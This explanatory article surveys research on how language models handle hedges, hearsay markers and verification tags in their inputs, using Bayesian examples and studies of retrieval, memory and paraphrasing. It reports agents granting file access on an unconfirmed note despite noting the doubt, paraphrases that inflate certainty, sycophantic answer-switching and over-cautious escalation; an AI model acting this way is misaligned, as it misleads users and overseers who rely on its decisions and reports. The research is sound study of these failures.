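# Do language models take account of uncertainty stated in their inputs?

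## What is an uncertainty marker, and how does it differ from a model's own confidence?

An uncertainty marker is any word, label or note in a language model's input that indicates how far to trust the text. Examples are an author's "may" or "reportedly", a date in a database, and an editor's "unverified". Models often work from text that somebody else wrote, such as web pages, medical reports, e-mails or notes from an earlier conversation, and that text often contains such markers. Whether a model takes them into account in its conclusions and keeps them in its output is a separate question from whether its own confidence reflects the limits of its knowledge, though the two are easy to confuse.

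Take an AI agent, a language model that makes decisions or carries out actions, whose job is to decide who may open which files. It has one note about an employee called Alice. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave agents notes of this sort and varied the wording. The claim might take any of these five forms:

- "Alice is an admin." The writer presents the claim as settled. A careful reader still has to decide how far to trust the writer, but the sentence gives no reason for doubt.
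- "Alice is probably an admin." The writer thinks the claim more likely true than false and leaves room for being wrong.
- "Alice is reportedly an admin." The writer heard this from somebody else. The reader learns neither who that was nor whether the writer believes it.
- "According to one user, Alice is an admin." This is also second-hand, but now the reader can ask about the source. A system administrator would know; Alice might have an interest in the answer.
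- "Alice is an admin (unverified)." Nobody has checked the claim, or nobody recorded the check. It may well be true.

### Kinds of marker

A hedge is a word inside the claim that weakens it, such as "probably", "may" or "suggests". A hearsay marker, such as "reportedly" or "rumour has it", shows that the writer only heard or read the claim. A provenance label shows where or when a claim came from, and can be a phrase like "according to one user", a file name, a date or a trust level. A verification tag, such as "unverified", is a label beside the claim that shows whether it has been checked. Markers can also raise trust, as the verification tag "Verified by IT" does, but anyone who can write the note can forge that tag.

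Researchers have no standard vocabulary for uncertainty markers. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the single term "epistemic markers" for hedges, tentative verbs such as "appear", and attributions to a source. Kwon distinguishes between "probably", "rumor has it" and "never verified" because agents respond to them differently.

The word "hedge" has changed meaning. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, introduced it for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and the paper's examples are about how well something fits a category. "A robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is simply a bird, but the same phrase suits a penguin. Lakoff also judged it true that Richard Nixon was "technically" a Quaker and false that Nixon was one "strictly speaking". These hedges don't express doubt, since a speaker who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" may be entirely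 sure of the facts. Later linguists widened the term to cover words that show how committed a speaker is to a statement, and research on language models uses it in that sense. "Alice is sort of an admin" means that her role only partly fits the category, whereas "Alice is probably an admin" means that the speaker is unsure whether she is one.

It is hard to say exactly how much doubt an uncertainty marker expresses. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed annotators answers that an AI model had phrased with varying confidence, and asked for the lowest and highest probability each phrasing suggested. The average range for English was about 23 percentage points wide, and some annotators' ranges for the same phrase did not overlap. So there is no exact probability that a model should infer from "probably".

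Hearsay markers raise a different difficulty, which linguists have debated for decades. Many languages have grammatical forms, called evidentials, that mark the source of information. A Turkish speaker uses *geldi* for an arrival they witnessed and *gelmiş* for one they did not. De Haan, in *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, found evidentials in 237 of 418 languages. English has none, so its speakers use ordinary words such as "reportedly".

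Linguists disagree about whether evidentials, such as hearsay forms, signal doubt. Frank Palmer held that they do, because a speaker who reports having been told something is declining to present it as fact. De Haan, in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality*, disagrees. A passer-by who sees a light on in John's house can say "John must be at home", "John may be at home" or "John is at home". The evidence is the same each time, so "must" and "may" convey how the speaker weighs it. On De Haan's view, an evidential indicates only that evidence of some kind exists, not how the speaker weighs it. De Haan cites a description of Iquito, a South American language, whose hearsay form "does not mean to cast doubt" on the statement.

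Such cases show that marking a claim as hearsay need not express doubt about it. They do not settle what "reportedly" means in English, since the argument is about grammatical forms and "reportedly" is an ordinary adverb. But even on de Haan's view, the writer of the note about Alice has not vouched for the claim, so the agent reading it has to judge how much to trust it.

An attribution such as "the user believes X" can be true even when X is false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that when a user states a mistaken belief, models often fact-check the claim and fail to acknowledge that the user holds it. In a note-taking app where the user wanted the belief recorded, the model has in effect ignored "I believe" and responded only to the claim.

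### The source's certainty and the model's

Three quantities need separate names.

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim. "X causes Y" sounds more certain than "X may cause Y". Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as independent of factuality, since a text can sound sure about a false claim.

A model's own confidence is how sure it is of an answer. Verbalised confidence is the confidence stated in its output, either as a percentage or through phrases such as "I think".

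The three can differ within a single answer. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Developers use RAG because what a model learned in training has gaps and goes out of date. Suppose such a system retrieves a page with the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge probably opened in 1932." The sentence expresses moderate certainty, but the model's own confidence may be close to 100% because the date appeared many times in its training data. The model might still write "I believe it opened in 1932", which expresses less certainty than it has.

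Now suppose the page is the model's only evidence about a village footbridge. The model then has no grounds for being more confident than the page's "probably". Yet it may assign almost all its probability to "1932", because the page gives no other date. That probability reflects the model's confidence about what the page contains and is little evidence of when the footbridge opened.

Terranova and colleagues compared four ways of measuring a model's own confidence, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages and 23 fairly small models. The most direct way is to use the model's output probabilities. At the point where the model must write A, B, C or D, the researcher takes the probability of each letter, rescales the four so that they add up to one, and keeps the largest. Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals. The researcher asks the same question ten times, for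 example, and if seven answers agree, confidence is 0.7. The researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or let it answer in hedged language and convert the hedge into a number using human ratings.

A good measure of confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. On multiple-choice questions, output probabilities were the best calibrated and the model's stated percentages were the worst. On free-form answers, output probabilities no longer did best. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedged wording, and both are very poor. The authors suspect that in longer answers output probabilities mostly track how fluent the text is. A model's "own confidence" therefore depends somewhat on how it is measured. Percentages and hedged wording are also verbalised confidence,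 used here to measure the model's own confidence, which is one reason the two are easily confused.

### What most research on uncertainty asks

Most research on uncertainty in language models concerns a model's own confidence and its verbalised confidence, and whether they match each other or the truth. For example, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether each used words like "perhaps" consistently, even if it used them differently from people. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled further answers to the same question and had another model check how many contradicted the sentence. Fewer contradictions meant higher own confidence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing "perhaps" to get the confidence that the model attaches to the word.

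These averages were fairly accurate on new questions from the same dataset, where they were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. On a different dataset they were off by 0.12 to 0.29. Much of the apparent stability in how the phrases ranked from least to most confident came from counting "no hedge at all" as one of the phrases. Without it, the rank correlation between datasets for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, had earlier defined a phrase's confidence as the share of answers containing it that were correct, and also found that the values changed from one dataset to another.

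Both studies examine only the hedges that a model produces, not those it receives. A model could pass either test perfectly, writing "perhaps" exactly when it is unsure, and still treat a claim marked "reportedly" in a document as plain fact. A model could also choose its own hedges at random but take careful account of other people's.

Work on retrieval can leave the same gap. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) uses a model's confidence before any search to decide whether fetching documents is worthwhile. This determines whether a page reaches the model, but doesn't address how the model treats a "probably" on that page. By 2023, researchers had put about 50 different markers into the prompts of question-answering models. In 2026, however, Shayegh, Ahmed and colleagues still called the ability to adapt answers to the certainty of retrieved information "underexplored" in *Can LLMs Take Retrieved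 Information with a Grain of Salt?*

### Using a marker and preserving it

A model uses an uncertainty marker when the marker changes its conclusion or decision. Researchers can test this by giving the model the same input with and without the marker and comparing the results. A cautious answer alone doesn't show that the model used the marker, because the caution may have another cause, such as the model's own low confidence about the topic.

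A model preserves a marker when it passes the claim on with the same expressed certainty as the source. Belem and colleagues write this as a difference,

$$\delta = c(\text{output}) - c(\text{source}),$$

where $c$ is the expressed certainty of a text between 0 and 1. A model that preserves the marker has $\delta = 0$. The words need not stay the same: "may cause" can become "possibly causes". When $\delta$ is above zero the rewrite sounds surer than its source, which is certainty inflation. In one of their examples a radiology report gives chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as a possible explanation, among others, for extra space behind the breastbone. The model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the report and attributed the space to COPD outright. The model had no decision to make here, so the question of use did not arise. The risk lies with a doctor who reads only the paraphrase.

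A model can preserve an uncertainty marker in its text without using it in its decision, or use it without preserving it. Kwon gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the note "Alice is reportedly an admin" when Alice actually had only viewer clearance. The model granted access as often as it did when the note stated the claim flatly, even though its written reasoning named the problem in 18 of 19 grants. In one case it observed that the clearance did not come from "a verified, authoritative source". GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B granted access at the same rate and never raised the doubt, so they neither used the marker nor preserved it. Kwon found the mentions of doubt by searching for keywords, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drove its choice, but neither limitation affects the finding that the grant rates were equal.

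A model can also use a hedge but fail to preserve it. For example, a medical assistant might read "possibly COPD", order another test because of the word "possibly", and then write "patient has COPD" in the summary for the next doctor.

Using a marker is not good in itself. How much it should change a conclusion depends on how reliable the source is and what other evidence there is. A model is over-cautious if it refuses, asks or escalates when the marked claim was sound and usable. For example, if "Alice is an admin (unverified)" is true, an agent that sends all of Alice's requests to a human is being over-cautious.

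Preserving markers matters most when a later step depends on text written by an earlier one. An agent that works over many sessions cannot keep every past conversation in its input. Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem therefore use a language model to rewrite conversations into short stored facts, which the agent looks up later. This is called memory consolidation. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) calls a memory system "a compressor with a database attached", and points out that developers tune it for brevity, speed and accurate retrieval, all of which favour dropping words that do not carry the answer. Hedges, attributions and dates are such words. In Kwon's tests, mem0 reduced a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to "Alice's clearance is admin", leaving no marker for an agent that reads the record later.

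## How much should a stated doubt change a conclusion?

A model that treats "probably" as if it were absent makes one mistake, and a model that refuses to act on anything marked "probably" makes another. To tell either from a correct response, one needs a standard for how far a report should move a conclusion. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, supplies one. In its odds form it reads

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

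Here $H$ is the claim and $E$ is the report. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds on the claim before the report arrives. The second is the likelihood ratio, the probability of such a report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

Suppose that one in five of the employees who ask for restricted files is an admin. Before reading any note about Alice, the agent should give the claim that she is an admin a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 0.25. What it should believe afterwards depends on the note (the frequencies are invented):

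- A system administrator writes "Alice is an admin". Administrators write such notes about 80% of admins and 4% of other employees, so the ratio is 20. The odds rise to 5 and the probability to 0.83.
- A colleague writes "Alice is probably an admin". Colleagues write this about 30% of admins and 10% of others, a ratio of 3. The odds rise to 0.75 and the probability to 0.43.
- A faulty script attaches "Alice is an admin" to employee records at random. The ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.2.

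The hedged note more than doubles the probability that the claim is true, so an agent that ignores the note loses information. But even with the note, the claim is more likely to be false than true.

A verification tag works in the same way. If nobody at the company ever checks these notes, "unverified" appears beside true and false claims equally often, so the tag has a ratio of 1 and the colleague's note still supports 0.43. "Unverified" does not mean "false", but a reader who would otherwise have assumed that somebody had checked the note learns from the tag that nobody has.

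In some settings, the tag counts against the claim. Suppose the IT department reviews every note within a week, and replaces "unverified" with "verified" on nine out of ten true claims and on no false ones. After a month, a true claim is only 0.1 times as likely as a false one to still have its "unverified" tag. If the colleague's note still has it, the probability that the claim is true falls from 0.43 to 0.07. The same word therefore calls for different responses in the two companies, and an agent can respond correctly only if it knows something about how each company tags its notes.

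### Repeated reports and prior knowledge

If two colleagues each write that Alice is probably an admin, multiplying the odds by 3 twice is right only if their reports are independent. The odds then become 2.25 and the probability 0.69. Bovens and Hartmann's *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines an independent source as one whose report depends only on the item it reports on, and not on what other sources report.

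A second colleague who repeats the first one's rumour does not meet that condition. The second note would have appeared whether or not Alice was an admin, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct probability is still 0.43. Counting the copy as new evidence would make a claim that is probably false seem probably true, and counting ten copies would raise its probability above 0.9999. This error is easy to make with search tools, because several retrieved pages may all derive from one press release, and repetition does sway models. Provenance labels help even when they don't indicate quality, because they can show that two reports have the same origin.

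What the reader knew beforehand also matters. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to the Sydney Harbour Bridge having opened in 1932, then retrieves a page with the sentence "The bridge probably did not open in 1932." If this hedged denial has a ratio of 1/3, the odds fall from 99 to 33 and the probability from 0.99 to 0.97. A model that keeps answering "1932" with almost the same confidence is therefore treating the doubt correctly. Even a flat denial with a ratio of 1/20 would leave the probability at 0.83.

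This defence works only if the model's confidence is justified. If the model is right on just 70% of the questions where it reports 99% confidence, it should start from 0.7, and the same hedged denial should lower that to 0.44. Terranova and colleagues found that models were poorly calibrated on free-form answers, so the claim that "the model already knew" needs checking case by case.

A change in probability need not change a decision, either. An agent should grant access when the expected harm of refusing exceeds the expected harm of granting. If wrongly granting access is nine times as harmful as wrongly refusing it, the agent should grant access only when the probability that Alice is entitled to it exceeds 0.9, so it should refuse her on any one of the three notes. If Alice only wants the canteen menu, the threshold might be 0.1, and the agent should grant access on any of them. In both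 cases, the agent should act the same way after a flat note and a hedged one. Kwon found that models granted access equally often after "reportedly" and after a flat claim, which is a fault only because file permissions call for a threshold between the two probabilities or above both.

### When the source's reliability is uncertain

The examples so far assume that the agent knows how reliable each writer is, but usually it has to work that out too. Bovens and Hartmann's *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* models sources that are less than fully reliable, meaning better than a randomiser but worse than a truth-teller. A randomiser's reports are unrelated to the facts, so they should not change the reader's confidence. For simplicity, the paper treats all sources as equally reliable, which is rarely true of a set of web pages.

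Suppose the flat note about Alice is unsigned. The agent thinks it equally likely that the writer was the system administrator or somebody guessing, who would write such a note about 20% of employees whether or not they were admins. To find the ratio, the agent averages the two writers' frequencies:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.50}{0.12} \approx 4.2.$$

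The probability that Alice is an admin rises to 0.51. The ratio of 4.2 is far below 10.5, the midpoint between the administrator's 20 and the guesser's 1, because most of the false notes come from the guesser. Even moderate doubt about who wrote a note therefore makes it much weaker evidence, however confident the wording.

The inference also works in reverse. If the agent later learns for certain that Alice is an admin, the probability that the administrator wrote the note rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If she turns out not to be one, it falls to 0.17, and the agent should give less weight to anything else that seems to come from the same writer.

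Work on legal evidence takes the same approach. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) treats a witness's credibility as another unknown, and evidence about it as "just another kind of evidence". Contradictions and untruths lower the witness's credibility, while good credentials and cogent reasoning raise it. Testimony from a discredited witness has little or no effect on the conclusion, rather than becoming evidence for the opposite.

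Agreement among independent witnesses should also change how much a reader trusts each one. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) describes a case where witnesses who sometimes lie report the colours of balls drawn from a box of unknown contents. After two witnesses report white, the reader should be about 95% confident in each report. If a third then reports black, confidence in each of the first two reports should drop to 83%, and confidence in the third should be only 76%, although all three witnesses are equally prone to lying. The figures for white and black can add up to more than 100% because the box may hold balls of both colours, so all three witnesses may be telling the truth. A model should likewise check whether two apparently conflicting sources could both be right before it discounts either.

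### What number does "probably" stand for?

Applying Bayes' rule requires numbers, but writers mostly express doubt in words. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalled that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%, but the chairman and his staff had understood it to mean something much lower. When Kent asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

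Kent and a colleague responded with a table that set "almost certain" at 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" at 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" at 30%, give or take 10. They reserved "possible", "may" and "might" for events whose odds the analyst could not estimate. Kent conceded that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a low probability, below 40, 30 or 20%. Kent did not apply the table exactly himself. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", but told readers to take it as about one chance in four.

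Some colleagues thought the project gave language a false precision. Kent called them the "poets" but admitted they had one strong point: many readers are poets too, and will miss a meaning the writer has carefully fixed. According to an editorial note published with Kent's essay, the attempt at quantification did not prevail.

People agree more about the meaning of some probability words than others. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. A table in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* gives 60–75% for "probably", 65–85% for "we believe" and 10–30% for "unlikely". Kent's central figure for "probable", 75%, is at the top of the Illinois range for "probably".

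Converting such a percentage into a likelihood ratio requires knowing the probability the writer started from. Suppose a colleague writes that Alice is "probably" an admin and means 75%. That figure is the colleague's conclusion, so it combines the evidence with the colleague's starting probability, which an agent can't infer from the word "probably". If the colleague started at 0.5, the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 3, and an agent that starts at 0.2 should end at 0.43. If the colleague also started at 0.2, knowing how few employees are admins, the ratio was 12 and the agent should end at 0.75.

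The vagueness of the word matters about as much. Suppose the colleague began at 0.5. If "probably" can mean anything in Kent's range of 63 to 87%, the agent should end between 0.30 and 0.63. With "a serious possibility", read as anything from 20 to 80%, it should end between 0.06 and 0.50, so a phrase that sounds like a warning could even justify lowering the estimate. A model shouldn't be marked wrong for answering 0.5 where the arithmetic gives 0.43, but it is reasonable to expect a hedged report to move the model less than a flat one from the same writer, other things being equal.

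Even that expectation fails for some writers, who hedge to be polite or because it is the norm in their profession. An accountant who is certain of an error may still write to a client, "I think there might be a small mistake in the March invoice." In Bayesian terms, the weight of a hedge depends on how often this writer uses those words when the claim is true and how often when it is false. If the accountant phrases every correction this way, the hedge carries no information and the reader should treat the sentence as a flat claim. Likewise, a legal disclaimer on every page of a website has no bearing on any particular sentence. A reader who knows the writer can adjust for such habits, but a model that sees one message from a stranger often can't, so it would be reasonable but wrong for it to doubt the accountant's claim because of the "might".

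### Three norms

Studies of how models handle uncertainty markers judge them by different norms, and the same answer can pass under one and fail under another.

One norm is to update as the evidence warrants, as Bayes' rule describes. This suits an agent that has to make a decision. But it is hard to apply in practice because, outside invented examples, nobody knows the right prior or likelihood ratio, so one can defend almost any answer by choosing suitable values.

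Another answer is that a model should follow the certainty that the text expresses. Shayegh and colleagues measure "context-certainty obedience", or how well a model's answers match the certainty expressed in the retrieved information. This is much easier to score, because the researcher writes the certainty into the passage. It also suits a developer who has chosen the documents and wants the model to defer to them. Shayegh and colleagues still give the model's own knowledge some role, because they count it as a failing when models struggle to recall what they knew before reading an uncertain passage. The danger is that writers control how certain their text sounds, so an obedient model would be fully convinced by a forged page that expresses no doubt.

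The remaining norm, which Belem and colleagues apply to paraphrases, is that a report should express exactly as much certainty as its source. This norm covers how the report is worded, not what the model should believe, so a summariser can follow it while passing on a claim despite strong evidence against it.

The table applies all three to hedged sentences, taking "probably" as 75% and assuming that each writer began at 0.5.

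| Hedged sentence | Probability before reading | As the evidence warrants | As sure as the text | Faithful report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The village footbridge is probably closed." | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | The footbridge is probably closed, according to the page. |
| "Alice is probably an admin." | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 | A colleague thinks Alice is probably an admin. |
| "The Harbour Bridge probably did not open in 1932." | 0.99 that it did | 0.97 that it did | 0.25 that it did | One page gives 1932 as probably wrong. |

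The norms lead to the same answer about the footbridge, because the page is the model's only information. Their answers diverge as the model has more information from elsewhere. For the Harbour Bridge, the answer "1932, almost certainly" follows Bayes' rule but not the text. It would also misreport the page if the user had asked for a summary. A good answer to an open question can satisfy both Bayes' rule and the reporting norm by saying that the bridge opened in 1932, although one page casts doubt on the date. It cannot also follow the text by giving the date a probability of 0.25. So a finding that models "fail" to respect a hedge is hard to interpret without knowing which norm the study applied and what information the models already had.

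### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The version dated 27 October 2025 had a section headed "Express uncertainty". Its rule of thumb was that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and should take more care the less sure it was and the more harm a wrong answer could do. The section ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It did not quantify how much better each outcome was than the next, so the ranking did not settle how sure a model should be before it drops a hedge.

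The listed causes of uncertainty were gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear user intent, questions with no definite answer, and predictions. A source's own doubt was not on the list, but it came up in one example, in which a user asks why a company called Acme wants to acquire another. The approved answer attributes the interest to "reports", offers possible reasons, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI marked two other answers as violations. One stated the reasons as fact, which is certainty inflation. The other was only a statement that it was hard to know and all speculation, which preserves the doubt but omits the possible reasons. Another approved answer, about the population of Paraguay, passed on a provenance label by giving the estimate's date and source.

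The section was a guideline, the weakest level of instruction, so context alone could override it. A stronger rule against lying covered deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. That rule could apply to a model that knowingly left out "unconfirmed", but probably not to one that dropped the word by accident while shortening a text.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. This emphasises the model's own confidence. The update also added guidance on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what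 people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new Spec similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI says the Spec describes behaviour it is working toward but its models do not yet fully show.

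## Do models answer differently when a retrieved passage is hedged?

Models respond to wording about certainty, but often too strongly or too weakly, and few studies have tested this directly. Most experiments on retrieved documents vary what a document claims, but not how certain it sounds. They show how much models trust documents in general, which helps in interpreting the few experiments on hedges, but they don't show how models respond to hedges.

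### Fifty ways to begin an answer

In an early experiment, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023, *Navigating the Grey Area*) put expressions of certainty and uncertainty in the question itself. They added the beginning of an answer to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France, I think it's…", and the model had to continue from there. The 50 openings included hedges ("It could be…"), boosters, which stress certainty ("I'm certain it's…"), attributions ("Wikipedia says it's…"), and phrases with factive verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true.

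Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, averaged 47% accuracy across four sets of questions after openings that expressed doubt and 40% after confident ones. They had considered that the model might ignore the openings, or that confident ones might raise its accuracy and doubtful ones lower it, but the results matched neither hypothesis. On a set of 200 trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 42% after "I'm certain it's…" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's…". On 53 questions about capital cities, it was right 14% of the time after "We realize it's…" and every time after many of the other openings. Attributions raised accuracy in three of the four sets.

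The researchers repeated the trivia test on five more models. Accuracy was higher after hedges than after boosters in every model except Ada, the weakest, where boosters were about one percentage point ahead. The gap was smaller in GPT-4, the strongest model, which scored 82% after hedges and 79% after boosters. The version of GPT-3 used in the main tests scored 47% and 39%. Factive verbs reduced accuracy more than boosters did, but again the reduction was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

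The rarity of an opening phrase does not seem to explain why confident phrasing made models less accurate, since rarity had almost no correlation with accuracy. Hedges didn't make the model surer of its correct answers either. In three of the four sets, it gave those answers slightly less probability after a hedge than after a confident opening, and spread the rest more evenly over the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues then searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and found that on question-and-answer websites, phrases of doubt tended to occur in answers and phrases of certainty in questions. For example, somebody who posts "I'm sure it's the battery" may be asking for help with a car. A model that has learned from such posts may be less likely to follow "I'm sure it's" with a correct answer. The researchers therefore suspected that the models were imitating patterns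 of language use.

The experiment shows that markers can change a model's output, but it doesn't show that the model used them as evidence. "I think it's…" gives no information about the capital of France, and it isn't followed by a claim it could weaken. A model that treated the openings purely as evidence would have scored the same after all 50. To test whether a model discounts a doubtful claim, researchers have to include one in the input.

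### Passages that differ in certainty

In May 2026, Shayegh and colleagues tested eight models for context-certainty obedience, meaning how closely the certainty of an answer matches that of the retrieved text. They found three systematic failures.

After reading an uncertain passage, models had trouble recalling facts they had learned in training. Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge possibly opened in 1942." If the passage makes the true date, 1932, harder to recall, the model may answer "1942" even though it interpreted "possibly" correctly.

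Earlier work that did not involve hedging found a similar difficulty. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) gave models text that contradicted their own knowledge, and they mostly followed the text. When the researchers told them to trust themselves, few models recovered their own answer more than 60% of the time on scientific and factual questions. They did better on common sense, where most models passed 60% with the most effective instruction. A rival answer in the input can therefore displace one the model knows even when the model is explicitly told it can ignore the input, which a hedge only implies.

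Shayegh and colleagues also found that models misinterpreted the certainty expressed. How serious this is depends on whether the passage uses words or numbers. "Probably" has no exact value, so a model that takes it as 65% when the researcher meant 75% has made no clear mistake. An explicit percentage leaves much less room for disagreement.

The remaining failure was that models relied too much on complex passages. This matters for RAG because real documents are rarely as simple as test sentences. In "The footbridge is probably closed", the hedge is right beside the claim. A council report might mention the closure in one paragraph and explain two paragraphs later that the engineer has not yet confirmed it. If complexity makes models rely too much on a passage, tests built from single sentences will overestimate how well models handle uncertainty in web pages, contracts and medical records.

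An interaction strategy that addressed all three failures reduced the models' errors by 25% on average without retraining.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, studied a similar question in terms of Bayes' rule. They varied how informative and reliable the evidence was, including how current it was and how credible its source was, and measured confidence through output probabilities, repeated sampling and the models' own statements. The models were confident and accurate when the evidence was true, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident and less accurate, though it should have left their confidence unchanged.

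Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer by itself and 80% sure after reading a hedged passage. The hedge may not have caused the drop, because an irrelevant passage might have lowered the model's confidence too. Testers can find out only by comparing the model's confidence after the hedged passage with its confidence after the same passage without the hedge.

### The marker or the model's own confidence?

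A model may reject a hedged claim because of the hedge or because it already had high confidence in a different answer. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how strongly a model's confidence in its own answer affects its use of unhedged documents.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), whose questions Shayegh and colleagues later used, tested whether models keep a correct answer when a document contradicts it. Wu, Wu and Zou asked six models factual questions, for example about drug dosages, and recorded each answer with the probability the model assigned to it. They then asked again, supplying a document in which they had changed the correct answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. When the changed answer was plausible, models abandoned a correct answer more than 60% of the time. Models adopted the document's answer more often when they had assigned a lower probability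 to their first answer.

The second finding is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which weakly held beliefs should move more. The first is harder to judge. Developers add documents because they usually contain better information than the model has, and a model that relies on them will sometimes follow a bad one. But a rate above 60% means that a model's correct knowledge offers little protection against a plausible error. These findings don't show how models treat hedges, because Wu and colleagues varied the answer in the document but not how certainly it was stated.

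Own confidence can also hide the effect of a hedge. Take a yes-or-no question, and reuse the invented likelihood ratios from the notes about Alice: 20 for a flat statement and 3 for one with "probably". The model should accept the claim when its probability passes one half, which happens when

$$\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \text{likelihood ratio} > 1.$$

When the passage states a claim flatly, the model answers with that claim if it already gave it a probability above about 0.05. When the passage hedges the claim, that prior probability must be above 0.25, so the hedge changes the answer only if the prior is between those two values.

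| Probability before reading | After the flat statement | After the hedged statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.03 | "No" both times |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.43 | "Yes" after the flat statement, "no" after the hedged one |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.75 | "Yes" both times |

Even a model that weighed every hedge perfectly would often give the same answer with and without it. A researcher who counted only changed answers might therefore conclude that the hedge has no effect and that only the model's own confidence matters. The hedge changes the probabilities in every row, so they are a better measure when a model can provide good estimates of them.

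### Giving way when unsure

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear, faces the same problem of interpretation. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) used entropy to measure how uncertain a model was about a multiple-choice question, then had a user suggest another answer. Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer and 2 bits when it is evenly split between four answers. The paper's premise was that if sycophancy were the only reason models adopt the user's answer, they should do so as often when they are sure as when they are unsure.

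Almost all the models switched to the user's answer more often when they were unsure. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched about 10% of the time when it was completely certain, and Qwen 2.5 32B about 25%. Both rates approached 100% as entropy neared 2 bits. The strength of the pattern varied by subject. For GPT-5.4, it was strong on business questions and weaker on medical diagnosis. Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 3 27B rarely switched on some datasets, however uncertain they were.

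Switching nearly every time at 2 bits of uncertainty can be reasonable. If four answers are equally likely, the slightest evidence for one makes it the best guess, so the model should adopt a user's suggestion unless it is worthless. By the same reasoning, "it might be B" should produce the answer B as often as "it is B" does. Switching when the model is completely certain is harder to defend, provided the certainty was justified. The experiment varied the model's uncertainty but not the user's, so it does not show whether a hesitant user has less influence than a confident one.

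*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found a related pattern with documents, in which models resisted a conflicting document more when their own answer was right. The paper had predicted the opposite, that overconfidence would make models resist most when they were wrong. Its explanation is that a fact the model has learned thoroughly is both more likely to be right and harder to override. The link between certainty and resistance was modest, at 0.17 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association. It appeared mainly when the task explicitly called on the model's own knowledge as well as the document. Otherwise, only Llama's resistance depended on its certainty.

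In the same study, 25.5% of DeepSeek's answers matched neither its own knowledge nor the document, compared with 0.7% to 5.9% for the other models. These answers included hedges and refusals, and DeepSeek gave them about equally often however certain it was.

### When reading makes a model confidently wrong

So far, a model's own confidence has meant its confidence before reading the document. Some systems instead measure confidence after reading, and pass the answer to a human if it seems low. This works only if the model isn't fully confident after reading a bad document.

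In *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) calculated uncertainty from the scores that models assign to possible next words. Correct information in the input raised both accuracy and confidence. Misleading information often led to confident wrong answers, which a check for low confidence would miss. A model's confidence after reading a document partly reflects how clear the document is.

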